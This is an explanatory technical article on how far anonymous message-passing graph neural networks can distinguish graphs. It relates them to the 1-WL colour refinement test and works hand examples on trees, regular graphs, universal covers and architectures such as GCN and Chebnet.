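# What anonymous message-passing networks can and cannot tell apart: the 1-WL test, trees, regular graphs and depth

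## Anonymous message-passing networks and the question of telling graphs apart

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model whose input is a graph, which is a set of nodes with edges joining some pairs. Molecules are graphs, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and so are social networks and citation networks. The model returns a prediction about the whole graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic, or about each node, such as how relevant a paper is to a given reader. The best-known family of these models works by message passing. Every node holds a vector of numbers, and each layer of the network replaces that vector with a new one, computed from the old one and from messages sent by neighbouring nodes. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, named the family message-passing neural networks, or MPNNs, after noticing that at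 least eight published models shared this pattern.

Some pairs of different graphs produce the same output in every anonymous message-passing network, whatever its weights. Sato (2020) points out in *A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks* that if two such graphs belong in different classes, no amount of training will make a network classify both correctly. For networks whose nodes all start out alike, two groups independently worked out in 2018 which pairs of graphs the networks cannot tell apart, by relating the networks to the 1-WL test, a much older procedure for comparing graphs.

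### The vocabulary of graphs

All graphs here are finite and undirected, with no edge joining a node to itself and at most one edge between any two nodes. The running example is the path a–b–c, whose edges are ab and bc. Two nodes are neighbours if they share an edge, and a node's degree is its number of neighbours, so b has degree 2 while a and c have degree 1. A graph is regular if all its nodes have the same degree. A triangle is regular because each node has two neighbours.

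The distance between two nodes is the number of edges on a shortest route between them, or infinity if no route exists. In the path, the distance is 1 from a to b and 2 from a to c. A graph is connected if every distance in it is finite. Its diameter is the largest distance between two nodes, which is 2 for the path. Its radius is the smallest r such that some node is within distance r of every other node, which is 1 for the path because b is adjacent to both ends. A tree is a connected graph with no cycles, so the path is a tree and the triangle is not.

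| Graph | Degrees | Diameter | Radius | Tree | Regular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path a–b–c | 1, 2, 1 | 2 | 1 | yes | no |
| Triangle | all 2 | 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| Ring of six nodes | all 2 | 3 | 3 | no | yes |
| Two separate triangles | all 2 | infinite | infinite | no | yes |

Two graphs are isomorphic if one can pair off their nodes so that neighbours correspond to neighbours and non-neighbours to non-neighbours. A graph with nodes 1, 2, 3 and edges 1–3 and 3–2 is isomorphic to a–b–c, because one can pair 3 with b, 1 with a and 2 with c. The six-ring and the two separate triangles both have six nodes, six edges and degree 2 throughout, but they are not isomorphic because only the six-ring is connected.

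### One layer, with numbers

Write $h_v^{(t)}$ for the vector at node $v$ after $t$ layers, and $N(v)$ for the set of neighbours of $v$. A layer computes

$$h_v^{(t)} = \mathrm{UPDATE}_t\Big(h_v^{(t-1)},\ \{\{\,\mathrm{MESSAGE}_t(h_u^{(t-1)}) : u \in N(v)\,\}\}\Big).$$

The double braces stand for a multiset, a collection in which repetitions count but order does not. For example, {{1, 1, 2}} equals {{2, 1, 1}} but not {{1, 2}}. MESSAGE and UPDATE are learned functions, usually small neural networks. Every node in a layer applies the same two functions, which may differ between layers. In the version of Gilmer and colleagues, the message can also depend on the receiving node's vector. This adds no power in principle, because UPDATE already takes that vector as an input and can compute the same result.

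After the last layer $T$, a readout turns all the node vectors into one output for the graph:

$$h_G = \mathrm{READOUT}\big(\{\{\,h_v^{(T)} : v \in V\,\}\}\big),$$

where $V$ is the set of all nodes. Adding the vectors up is the simplest choice. The number of layers $T$ is the depth of the network.

Morris, Ritzert and colleagues (2018), in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural*, one of the two 2018 papers, use a layer simple enough to run by hand. It multiplies the node's old vector by one weight matrix and the sum of its neighbours' vectors by another, adds the two, and applies a fixed nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. Let every vector be a single number, start every node of the path a–b–c at 1, and take the weights to be 1 for the old value and 2 for the neighbours' sum. Then:

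- a becomes 1·1 + 2·1 = 3
- b becomes 1·1 + 2·(1 + 1) = 5
- c becomes 1·1 + 2·1 = 3

A summing readout gives 11. A second layer with the same weights gives a = 3 + 2·5 = 13, b = 5 + 2·(3 + 3) = 17 and c = 13, for a total of 43. After one layer, each number depends only on the node's own degree. After two, the number at a also depends on the degree of b, and therefore on the presence of c, two steps away. In general, $t$ layers carry information across a distance of at most $t$, which is why results about depth often involve the graph's diameter.

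On the triangle, one layer with the same weights gives every node the value 1 + 2·2 = 5, and the readout is 15. This network gives the path and the triangle different outputs.

### What makes a network anonymous

A network is anonymous when only the pattern of edges distinguishes one node from another. All nodes begin with the same vector and apply the same functions, and the order of the functions' inputs does not affect their output. The calculation above met these conditions.

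Geerts, Mazowiecki and Pérez (2020), in *Let's Agree to Degree*, use "anonymous" more narrowly, for networks whose messages depend only on the labels of the nodes involved, and contrast these with degree-aware networks. The difference matters little here. A single summing layer already computes something equivalent to the degree, as the values 3, 5, 3 show, and Jegelka (2022), in *Theory of Graph Neural Networks*, reports that networks that normalise by degree can also match the 1-WL test, provided the test gets one more round.

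Renaming the nodes cannot change the output of an anonymous network. Take a graph $G$ and rename each node $v$ as $\pi(v)$, carrying the edges along, to get a graph $G'$. By induction, after every layer the vector at $\pi(v)$ in $G'$ equals the vector at $v$ in $G$. Before the first layer this holds because all vectors are equal. Suppose it holds after $t-1$ layers. The neighbours of $\pi(v)$ in $G'$ are exactly the nodes $\pi(u)$ for which $u$ is a neighbour of $v$ in $G$, so $\pi(v)$ and $v$ receive the same multiset of messages. Their old vectors are also equal, so UPDATE returns the same vector for both, and the statement holds after $t$ layers. After the last layer, READOUT receives the same multiset from both graphs, so the output is the same.

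An ordinary neural network does not guarantee the same answer when a graph's nodes are reordered. Kostylev explains in *Foundations of Graph Neural Networks (A Logician’s View)* that such a network needs its inputs in a fixed order, so one graph can be entered in many forms. Graphs are commonly written as a table with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge. For the path with edges ab and bc, the rows are 010, 101, 010 if the nodes are ordered a, b, c, and 011, 100, 100 if they are ordered b, a, c. An ordinary network may give different answers for these two tables, and only training can correct this.

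So an anonymous network never separates isomorphic graphs, as it should. But the same proof shows that it also can't distinguish two nodes if a symmetry of the graph maps one to the other. For example, swapping a and c maps the path to itself, so a and c have equal vectors at every depth and for every choice of weights.

### Identical processors, and molecules

This difficulty is older than graph neural networks. In 1980 Dana Angluin asked how much the processors in a computer network must know about their own identities, each other's identities and the wiring before the network can do anything useful. Kranakis (1996) calls this the first serious study of anonymous networks in *Symmetry and Computability in Anonymous Networks*. Krebs and Verbitsky (2014) describe the model in *Universal covers, color refinement, and two-variable counting logic*, and it is close to an MPNN. Processors sit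 at the nodes of a graph and exchange messages with their neighbours in each unit of time. They start out identical, those of equal degree run the same program, and they have unlimited computing power.

A standard task for anonymous processors is leader election, in which exactly one processor has to end in the state "elected". On the path a–b–c this is easy, because only b has two neighbours. On a ring of four it is impossible, because all four processors start in the same state, receive the same messages and so always move to the same next state. Angluin used colour refinement, another name for the 1-WL test, to work out which networks such processors cannot distinguish. Kranakis lists eight assumptions that authors in this field adopt or drop, which makes at least 256 combinations, and results for one version of "anonymous" do not automatically hold for another. An MPNN is the version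 in which the processors work in step, make no random choices and cannot tell which neighbour sent which message.

Nodes in real datasets usually carry features. Gilmer and colleagues gave each atom a starting vector that recorded its element, whether it belonged to an aromatic system, how many hydrogens it carried and a few other chemical properties. Water (H–O–H) and carbon dioxide (O–C–O) are both three-node paths, so a fully anonymous network that ignored bond types would give them the same output. Including the elements in the starting vectors makes the two molecules differ before the first layer. Some atoms remain indistinguishable, though. The two hydrogens of water have identical vectors at every layer, as do the six carbons of benzene. Morris and colleagues state their theorems for graphs with labels of this kind and let the 1-WL test start from the same labels, so chemical features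 help a network tell more graphs apart, but the 1-WL test still limits it. Only features that distinguish every node, such as unique identifiers, remove anonymity entirely.

### What "can tell apart" means

A family of networks can tell two graphs apart if at least one network in the family gives them different outputs. The family fixes the form of the computation, such as the summing layer above, but leaves the depth, vector lengths and weights free. The summing family can tell the path from the triangle, since weights 1 and 2 gave 11 for the path and 15 for the triangle. With weights 1 and 0, every node would stay at 1 and both readouts would be 3, but this doesn't count against the family because other weights separate the two graphs.

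Proving that a family *cannot* tell two graphs apart therefore requires an argument that covers every choice of weights. One of the two main theorems of Morris and colleagues is that, for all weights, if the 1-WL test gives two nodes the same colour after $t$ rounds, they have the same vector after $t$ layers. The other is that weights exist for which the network's vectors separate exactly the nodes that the test separates.

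Kostylev is careful to note that the definition also allows a different network for each pair of graphs. Requiring one network with fixed weights to work for all graphs would be much stronger. No network of the kind above reproduces the 1-WL test on every graph, because its depth is fixed and the test may need any number of rounds.

These results concern which functions a network can represent. Jegelka treats this separately from how well a network fitted to a finite sample does on new graphs. If no weights represent a function, no training procedure can find them, but the existence of such weights does not guarantee that a trained network will do well on new graphs. In *What graph neural networks can and cannot learn*, Loukas trained networks to detect a cycle of four nodes, using 1,000 directed graphs for training and 200 more for testing. With identical starting vectors, the network failed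 even on the graphs it had trained on. Assigning distinct identifiers afresh in each graph removed the obstacle of anonymity, but the network still failed to generalise.

Telling nodes apart is also different from telling graphs apart. Grohe (2021), in *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, defines a method as distinguishing two nodes if it assigns them different values, and two graphs if the multisets of values over all their nodes differ. A method can therefore distinguish two graphs without distinguishing a node in one from a node in the other. One layer with weights 1 and 2 gives every node of a triangle and every node of a six-ring the value 5, and no other weights or depth would separate these nodes, because each has two neighbours just like itself. The summed readouts are still different, 15 for the triangle and 30 for the six-ring, because the ring has twice as many nodes.

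### Three claims

Loukas (2020), in *How hard is to distinguish graphs with graph neural networks?*, writes that anonymous MPNNs cannot distinguish regular graphs with the same number of nodes, but can recognise trees if the network's depth exceeds the tree's diameter. Both results follow from the equivalence between anonymous MPNNs and the 1-WL test, according to Loukas.

The equivalence means that an anonymous MPNN can tell two graphs apart exactly when the 1-WL test can. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, the other of the two 2018 papers, proved that no MPNN does better than the test, and that a network does as well if it has enough layers and its functions never send two different inputs to the same output. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) stresses that a network can be subject to the 1-WL bound without reaching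 it, and many popular designs fall short of it. The equivalence is now a standard result, and the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) presents it as the answer to which graphs a message-passing network can separate.

The claim about trees is the encouraging one, but "recognise" could mean telling a tree apart from every other tree or from every other graph. The condition on depth is also ambiguous, because a depth greater than the diameter might be sufficient but not necessary.

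As worded, the claim about regular graphs is too strong and needs the words "and the same degree". The six-ring and the complete graph on six nodes, in which every node is a neighbour of the other five, are both regular and both have six nodes. But one layer with weights 1 and 2 takes the nodes of the ring to 1 + 2·2 = 5 and those of the complete graph to 1 + 2·5 = 11, so the readouts are 30 and 66. With the added words, the claim covers the six-ring and two separate triangles, a pair that Grohe also cites as one the test cannot separate. Both readouts are 30 for weights 1 and 2, but this shows only that one network fails on the pair, while the claim is that every network does.

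## Running the 1-WL test by hand

The 1-WL test has no weights, so it can settle a claim about every network at once. It sorts the nodes of both graphs into classes called colours, and neighbouring nodes may share a colour.

### The procedure

Put the two graphs side by side and treat them as one graph in two parts. Then:

1. Give every node colour 0. If the nodes carry features, such as chemical elements, give each distinct feature its own colour instead.
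2. For each node, write down its current colour together with the multiset of its neighbours' colours.
3. Give each distinct pair from step 2 a fresh colour name. Nodes with equal pairs get the same name, whichever graph they are in.
4. Count the nodes of each colour in each graph. If the counts differ, stop: the graphs are not isomorphic.
5. If the counts agree and step 3 split no colour class, stop: the test cannot distinguish the graphs. Otherwise go back to step 2.

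Steps 2 and 3 make up one round. In symbols, the colour $C^{t+1}(v)$ of node $v$ after round $t+1$ is

$$C^{t+1}(v) = \big(C^t(v),\ \{\{\,C^t(u) : u \in N(v)\,\}\}\big),$$

up to the choice of name. Because the new colour contains the old one, classes can split but never merge, and $n$ nodes allow at most $n-1$ rounds that split anything. Step 5 may stop at the first round without a split, because the next round would only write down the same pairs under new names.

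The final colouring is stable, which means that any two nodes of one colour have the same number of neighbours of each colour. A graph can have many stable colourings, including the trivial one that gives every node its own colour. Berkholz, Bonsma and Grohe (2015), in *Tight Lower and Upper Bounds for the Complexity of Canonical Colour Refinement*, prove that exactly one is coarsest, meaning that every other stable colouring only subdivides its colour classes. The procedure reaches this colouring because no round can separate two nodes that share a colour in some stable colouring.

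### Two trees with the same degrees

Tree A has a centre c with arms of length 1, 1 and 3. Tree B has a centre d with arms of length 1, 2 and 2.

```
Tree A                     Tree B

    p                              r
    |                              |
q - c - x - y - z          t - s - d - u - v
```

Each has six nodes, five edges and the degrees 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1. In round 1 all the neighbours have colour 0, so a node's pair records only how many neighbours it has. Call the new colours 1, 2 and 3 after the degrees. Both trees then have three nodes of colour 1, two of colour 2 and one of colour 3, and the test goes on to round 2:

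| Own colour; neighbours' colours | New colour | Nodes in A | Nodes in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1; {{2}} | 4 | z | t, v |
| 1; {{3}} | 5 | p, q | r |
| 2; {{1, 2}} | 6 | y | none |
| 2; {{1, 3}} | 7 | none | s, u |
| 2; {{2, 3}} | 8 | x | none |
| 3; {{1, 1, 2}} | 9 | c | none |
| 3; {{1, 2, 2}} | 10 | none | d |

The counts differ, so the trees are not isomorphic. Round 2 distinguishes them because the two nodes of degree 2 are neighbours in A but not in B.

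The test could stop here, but one more round is useful for later. These are all the colours through round 3:

| Round | c | p | q | x | y | z | d | r | s | t | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 18 | 13 | 13 | 17 | 15 | 11 | 19 | 14 | 16 | 12 | 16 | 12 |

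After round 3 the trees have no colour in common. The colouring is now stable, because the only nodes that still share a colour (p and q, s and u, t and v) are mirror images of each other.

We can run the small summing network from the previous section on the same trees, with weight 1 for a node's old value and 2 for its neighbours' sum. After two layers the nodes of A hold 29, 17, 17, 29, 21, 13 and those of B hold 33, 17, 25, 13, 25, 13, in the order of the table. These multisets differ, but both add up to 126, so a summing readout cannot distinguish the trees. The network also gives c and x the same value, 29, although their colours differ. After a third layer the totals are 594 for A and 610 for B. The test therefore separates the trees in two rounds, but a network with particular weights may need more than two layers.

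*Lovász Meets Weisfeiler and Leman* (Dell, Grohe and Rattan, 2018) defines a round that leaves out the node's own colour and uses only its neighbours' colours. This saves writing and changes nothing if all nodes start with colour 0, because the neighbours' colours then determine the node's previous colour. It can go wrong when the starting colours come from node features. For example, a lone carbon atom and a lone oxygen atom would both get the empty multiset, and so the same colour.

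### Why both graphs need one list of colours

Both graphs need to share one list of colour names. If each has its own list, comparing their colours can make graphs that 1-WL cannot tell apart look different, or graphs that it can tell apart look the same.

When comparing two graphs, both need the same list of colour names. In the six-ring and the complete graph on six nodes, for example, all nodes within a graph look alike, so each graph has a single colour class in every round. Someone who names that class "1" in both graphs will count six nodes of colour 1 in each and miss the difference. With a shared list, "two neighbours of colour 0" and "five neighbours of colour 0" get different names in round 1.

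The second fault can arise when the nodes of each graph get names in the order they come up. Consider two copies of the path a–b–c. If the first copy starts from a, its ends get colour 1 and its middle gets colour 2. If the second starts from b, these colours are swapped. One copy then has two nodes of colour 1 and the other has only one, so two identical graphs appear to be different. Sorting the pairs before naming them fixes this. Berkholz and colleagues call a colouring canonical if it avoids this fault, and they remark that the fast algorithms published before theirs do not seem to guarantee a canonical colouring. Sorting within each graph does not fix the first fault, but colouring the two graphs as one, as in the procedure above, fixes both.

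Without renaming, the colours would be nested pairs. These mean the same thing in every graph, but Krebs and Verbitsky point out that their length grows exponentially with the number of rounds. In the complete graph on six nodes, each new colour contains six old ones, so after ten rounds a single colour would contain 6¹⁰ (about 60 million) zeros. With renaming, two graphs of $n$ nodes each never need more than $2n$ names at a time.

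### A one-sided answer

If the counts differ, the graphs are not isomorphic. The induction that proves renaming nodes cannot change a network's output also applies to colours, so isomorphic graphs have equal counts in every round.

Equal colour counts do not prove that two graphs are isomorphic. In the six-ring and in the two separate triangles, every node has two neighbours of colour 0, so round 1 gives all twelve nodes the same new colour. Since no class has split, the test stops, with six nodes of that colour in each graph. *Homomorphism Indistinguishability Beyond Graphs* (2026) describes the test as sound but not complete. Equal counts at a stable colouring do show that no anonymous MPNN of any depth separates the two graphs, by the equivalence between these networks and 1-WL.

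### What a colour records

A colour name such as 14 is arbitrary, but the class of nodes it labels has a concrete meaning, which comes from the graph's universal cover. The universal cover is a tree of all the walks from a starting node that never turn straight back along the edge they have just used. The starting node is the root, and each walk branches into its possible next steps. If the graph is itself a tree, the universal cover is the same tree. If the graph has a cycle, walks can go round it forever, so the universal cover is infinite.

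Krebs and Verbitsky prove (Lemma 2.6) that two nodes have the same colour after $t$ rounds exactly when their universal covers, cut off at depth $t$, are isomorphic as rooted trees. The drawing shows these cut-off covers for node p of tree A (left), node r of tree B (middle) and node h of a third graph (right). The third graph is a triangle e, f, g with h attached to e.

```
depth      from p        from r        from h

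  0          p             r             h
             |             |             |
  1          c             d             e
            / \           / \           / \
  2        q   x         s   u         f   g
               |         |   |         |   |
  3            y         t   v         g   f
               |                       |   |
  4            z                       e   e
```

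Down to depth 2 the three trees have the same shape, a root with one child and two grandchildren, so all three nodes have colour 5 after round 2. At depth 3 the tree from p has one node where the others have two, so in the table p has colour 13 while r and h both have colour 14. Nodes r and h separate in round 4, because the walks from r have ended and those from h continue round the triangle.

The proof is by induction on $t$. The difficulty is that the tree from a neighbour includes the step back to the starting node, which the starting node's own tree leaves out. Dell and colleagues avoid this by using a variant in which walks may turn back. The tree of depth $t+1$ from a node is then the node with its neighbours' depth-$t$ trees attached below it. A round of the test combines the neighbours' colours in the same way, so the induction is immediate. Dell and colleagues credit this description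 of the test to Angluin's 1980 work on anonymous processors, mentioned in the previous section. Krebs and Verbitsky note that two nodes have matching trees of one kind at a given depth exactly when they have matching trees of the other kind.

The cut-off tree is therefore all the information that an anonymous MPNN can give a node in $t$ layers. Node h is one step from a triangle and node r is in a graph without cycles, but no such network with three layers or fewer gives them different vectors.

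### Graphs that cover one another

A connected graph H covers a graph G if the nodes of H can be mapped onto the nodes of G so that each node's neighbours match one-to-one with the neighbours of its image. For example, the six-ring covers the triangle. If the ring's nodes are numbered 0 to 5 and the triangle's nodes 0 to 2, the map sends each ring node to its remainder after division by 3. Ring node 0 has neighbours 1 and 5, which go to 1 and 2, the two neighbours of triangle node 0.

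Angluin observed that anonymous processors cannot tell a network from a network that covers it. The same holds for colours. In round 0, every node of the cover H has the same colour as its image in G. If this is true in one round, a node and its image also have the same multiset of neighbours' colours, so their colours match in the next round. A connected graph G and its cover H therefore use the same colours in every round. The number of nodes of each colour can differ, but only by a fixed factor, because *A Topological characterisation of Weisfeiler-Leman equivalence classes* (2022) shows that every node of G is the image of equally many nodes of H. For the ring and the triangle, the factor is 2.

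Counting nodes still separates the ring from the triangle, but a network that must answer at each node cannot use the counts. No anonymous MPNN can report at every node whether that node lies on a triangle, because it would have to give different answers at a ring node and at its image in the triangle.

Krebs and Verbitsky also prove a converse. If two connected graphs, each with at most $n$ nodes, have no common cover, then they have no common colour from round $2n-1$ onward, if not earlier. Trees A and B have six nodes each, so the bound is 11, but round 3 was enough. If two connected graphs have a common cover and the same number of nodes, their colour counts agree in every round, so the test cannot tell them apart.

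### What it costs to run

The procedure as given goes through every edge in every round. This is wasteful on a long path, because the differences start at the two ends and move inward by one node per round. A path with a million nodes needs about half a million rounds, or about $10^{12}$ steps.

Faster algorithms look only at classes that have just changed. They take one class R from a to-do list, count each node's neighbours in R, split the other classes by these counts, and put the new pieces on the list. If the class that split had already left the list, its largest piece can stay off, because the counts for the whole class have already been used and those for the largest piece follow by subtraction. Each time a node's class returns to the list, it is therefore at most half its former size, so it returns at most about $\log_2 n$ times. A graph with $n$ nodes and $m$ edges takes $O((n+m)\log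 n)$ steps in total, which is tens of millions for the path.

Berkholz and colleagues credit the first proof of this bound to Cardon and Crochemore, and the trick of skipping the largest piece to Hopcroft's work on finite automata. All known algorithms for the problem work by splitting classes, and Berkholz and colleagues also built graphs on which every such algorithm takes on the order of $(n+m)\log n$ steps, even if it always picks the best class to process next.

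These algorithms handle one class after another, which suits a graphics processor (GPU) badly. In *Scaling Weisfeiler-Leman Expressiveness Analysis to Massive Graphs with GPUs*, Biondi, Tribastone and Tschaikowski (2026) returned to processing all classes in each round. Their program draws a random 64-bit number for each colour, gives it to all nodes of that colour, and adds up the numbers over each node's neighbours. Nodes of the same colour with different sums go into different classes. Each round works like a summing network layer with random numbers in place of learned vectors. The chance of a wrong result is at most one in a billion. In the worst case the method is slower than the classical one, but GPUs compute such sums quickly. On a Twitter graph with 1.5 billion edges, one GPU took 6.7 seconds, against 935 for a classical algorithm on one processor core. The gain varies a lot. On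 a web graph with 1.2 billion edges, the times were 121 and 144 seconds.

The same program computed stable colourings of three web graphs with 33 to 48 billion edges in 8 to 52 minutes on eight GPUs. That many edges do not fit in one GPU's memory, so the program processes them in batches and gives a separate colour to any node whose edges fall into several batches. The resulting colouring is stable but may be finer than the coarsest one. On eleven smaller graphs, where Biondi and colleagues could check, it came within 5% of the coarsest. No MPNN can therefore tell apart two nodes with the same colour, but some nodes with different colours may also be indistinguishable.

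### Where the test came from, and a trap in its name

People have discovered the algorithm independently many times. Stephen Unger's 1964 program *GIT* (Graph Isomorphism Tester) included a form of it as one of several partial methods. Unger estimated that comparing two 15-node graphs by brute force might take 40 years on a very fast computer of the day. A year later, H. L. Morgan needed to number the atoms of a molecule so that the same compound always got the same database entry. According to the course slides *Morgan's Algorithm* (2026), Morgan started with each atom's degree and repeatedly updated its value using those of the neighbouring atoms.

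The problem behind the 1968 paper also came from chemistry. According to Ponomarenko's *The original paper by Weisfeiler and Leman*, G. E. Vladuts, an expert on chemical databases, posed it to Weisfeiler and Leman. Their paper, *The Reduction of a Graph to Canonical Form*, describes the refinement of nodes, the test now named after them, only as a warm-up and notes that it resembles Morgan's method. Their own contribution was to colour ordered pairs of nodes. In *An Optimal Lower Bound on the Number of Variables for Graph Identification*, Cai, Fürer and Immerman (1992) proposed calling node refinement the one-dimensional Weisfeiler-Lehman method and the colouring of $k$-tuples of nodes the $k$-dimensional version.

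Two versions of the $k$-dimensional test are easy to confuse because both are called "$k$-WL". For $k = 2$, both start by colouring a pair (u, v) according to whether u and v are equal, adjacent or neither. In the version of Cai and colleagues, each round then records, for every node w, the colours of (u, w) and (w, v) together. The other version, which Grohe calls oblivious, records the colours of all the pairs (u, w) in one multiset and those of all the pairs (w, v) in another, so it doesn't record which colours came from the same w.

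The six-ring and the two triangles show what this loses. If u and v are neighbours, exactly one w is adjacent to both in the two triangles and none is in the six-ring, so the version of Cai and colleagues separates the graphs in one round. In the oblivious version, both multisets contain one "equal", two "adjacent" and three "neither" in either graph, and the test stops without separating them. *A Short Tutorial on The Weisfeiler-Lehman Test And Its Variants* (2022) explains that, in general, the oblivious colour of a pair amounts to the 1-WL colours of its two nodes, so oblivious 2-WL has exactly the power of 1-WL. *Weisfeiler and Leman go Machine Learning* (2021) reports that for $k \ge 2$ the version of Cai and colleagues in dimension $k$ has the same power as the oblivious one in dimension $k+1$.

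In papers on graph learning, plain "$k$-WL" usually means the oblivious version, so an architecture that reaches the power of 2-WL may be no more powerful than 1-WL. Chen, Villar and colleagues (2020) proved in *Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?* that 2-IGNs, networks that store a vector for every pair of nodes, reach the power of 2-WL. They use the oblivious test, so on graphs without edge features 2-IGNs separate exactly the same pairs of graphs as 1-WL, even though their memory grows with the square of the number of nodes.

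## Why the networks and the test have the same power, and which aggregation attains it

The proof that no anonymous MPNN does better than the 1-WL test is short and holds whatever functions the network uses. The proof that some networks match the test depends on how a node combines its neighbours' vectors, because adding, averaging and taking the maximum differ in which neighbourhoods they can distinguish.

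### Equal colours force equal vectors

If nodes v and w, in the same graph or in different ones, have the same colour after $t$ rounds of the test, then they have the same vector after $t$ layers of a network, whatever its weights.

The proof is by induction on $t$. Before the first layer, nodes with the same starting colour have the same starting vector. Now assume the claim for $t-1$, and let $v$ and $w$ have the same colour after round $t$. This colour records a node's previous colour and the multiset of its neighbours' previous colours, so $v$ and $w$ agree in both. Because their previous colours agree, they have the same vector after $t-1$ layers. Because the multisets agree, we can match the neighbours of $v$ one-to-one with those of $w$ so that matched nodes had the same previous colour and therefore have the same vector. So $v$ and $w$ receive the same multiset of messages, and UPDATE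 returns the same vector for both.

In trees A and B from the previous section, for example, nodes p and r share colour 5 after round 2, and the summing network gives both the value 17 after two layers.

The pairing also works for whole graphs. If two graphs have equal colour counts after $t$ rounds, we can pair off all their nodes so that partners have the same colour. Partners then have equal vectors, so READOUT receives the same multiset from both graphs and returns the same output. If the test stops without separating the graphs, their colour counts also agree in every later round, so extra layers do not help.

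The proof uses five assumptions:

1. Nodes with the same starting colour have the same starting vector.
2. In any one layer, all nodes of both graphs apply the same functions.
3. A node's new vector depends only on its old vector and on the multiset of its neighbours' old vectors.
4. The readout depends only on the multiset of final vectors.
5. The test runs for at least as many rounds as the network has layers.

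Xu and colleagues and Morris and colleagues both prove the 1-WL bound for arbitrary aggregation and update functions, so a wider network or longer training cannot get round it. The bound also covers attention networks, in which a node gives its neighbours unequal weights. In the formula Sato gives, a neighbour's weight is computed from the vectors of the two nodes and divided by a total over all the neighbours, so it depends only on the node's own vector and the multiset of its neighbours' vectors.

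Dropping an assumption can break the bound. Unique identifiers, for example, violate the assumption about starting vectors. A readout that also received the number of connected pieces would separate the six-ring from two triangles. Two less obvious violations occur in well-known architectures.

### Neighbours' degrees put a network one round ahead

The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling, one of the most popular designs, scales each message by the degrees of both nodes involved. Writing $d_v$ for the degree of $v$, its layer is

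$$h_v^{(t)} = \sigma\Big(\tfrac{1}{1+d_v}\,h_v^{(t-1)}W + \sum_{u \in N(v)} \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{(1+d_v)(1+d_u)}}\,h_u^{(t-1)}W\Big),$$

where $W$ is a weight matrix and $\sigma$ a fixed nonlinear function. The new vector at $v$ depends on the degrees of its neighbours, which their old vectors need not contain. In the test, a node's degree only enters its colour in round 1, and its neighbours find out in round 2.

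Geerts and colleagues show the resulting lead on a six-node tree that happens to be tree A, with three different starting vectors. The lead is also there if every node starts at 1 and the weight is 1. Nodes x and y both have degree 2, so the test gives them the same colour after round 1. After one GCN layer they differ:

- x, with neighbours of degree 3 and 2, becomes 1/3 + 1/√12 + 1/3 ≈ 0.955
- y, with neighbours of degree 2 and 1, becomes 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/√6 ≈ 1.075

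The lead never exceeds one round, because an anonymous network can imitate any degree-aware one with a delay of one layer. In the first layer, every node sends the message 1. Each node sums the messages it receives, which gives its degree, and stores this number next to its vector. From then on the messages can carry the sender's degree, so layer $t+1$ of the anonymous network can do what layer $t$ of the degree-aware network did. The test therefore separates in $t+1$ rounds everything that a degree-aware network separates with $t$ layers. With unlimited depth, the two families of networks separate the same graphs.

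Dividing only by a node's own degree, as in averaging, does not put a network ahead of the test. A node can count its incoming messages within the layer, so its new vector still depends only on its old vector and the multiset of its neighbours' vectors, as assumed.

### A number computed from the whole graph

Chebnet is an older design whose layers use the graph's Laplacian. In its normalised form, this is a matrix $L$ with 1s on the diagonal and the entry $-1/\sqrt{d_u d_v}$ for every pair of neighbours $u$ and $v$. Chebnet rescales it to $2L/\lambda_{\max} - I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $L$, the largest factor by which $L$ stretches a vector without changing its direction. This eigenvalue depends on the whole graph, so nodes in different graphs can apply different functions even when the trained weights are the same, which violates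 the assumption that both graphs use the same functions.

Balcilar, Héroux and colleagues (2021), in *Breaking the Limits of Message Passing Graph Neural Networks*, prove that Chebnet can therefore separate some graphs that the test cannot, if the graphs are not regular and their largest eigenvalues differ. Their example is a pair of molecules with ten carbon atoms each. Decalin consists of two six-rings that share an edge, and bicyclopentyl of two five-rings joined by an edge. The 1-WL test cannot tell the two carbon skeletons apart. In both, two neighbouring atoms have degree 3, each of them has two neighbours of degree 2, and the remaining four atoms each have two neighbours of degree 2.

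The largest eigenvalue of $L$ for a connected graph is 2 if the nodes can be coloured black and white so that every edge joins a black node to a white one, and smaller otherwise. Decalin allows such a colouring, but a five-ring does not, so the value for bicyclopentyl is smaller, about 1.842. If every node starts at 1, multiplying by $L$ gives 1 − 1/3 − 2/√6 ≈ −0.150 at a carbon of degree 3 in both molecules. The rescaled matrix then gives −1.150 in decalin and −1.163 in bicyclopentyl, so the vectors differ after one layer.

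This trick has no effect on regular graphs when all nodes start out equal. On a regular graph of degree $d$, multiplying by $L$ gives 1 − $d$·(1/$d$) = 0 at every node, and zero stays zero whichever eigenvalue we divide it by. The six-ring and the two triangles have different largest eigenvalues, 2 and 1.5, but Chebnet still cannot tell them apart.

Balcilar and colleagues also measured the effect on 600 pairs of graphs that the 1-WL test cannot separate. Chebnet with random weights separated 529 of them, while GCN, an attention network and the GIN described below separated none. In each of the other 71 pairs, the two graphs had the same largest eigenvalue. People usually set $\lambda_{\max}$ to 2 for every graph instead of computing it, which removes Chebnet's advantage.

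### If no step loses information, the network matches the test

For a network to match the test, Xu and colleagues require three of its functions to be injective, meaning that each gives different outputs for different inputs. These are the aggregation, which turns the multiset of neighbours' vectors into one vector; the update, which combines that vector with the node's own; and the readout. The network also needs as many layers as the test needs rounds.

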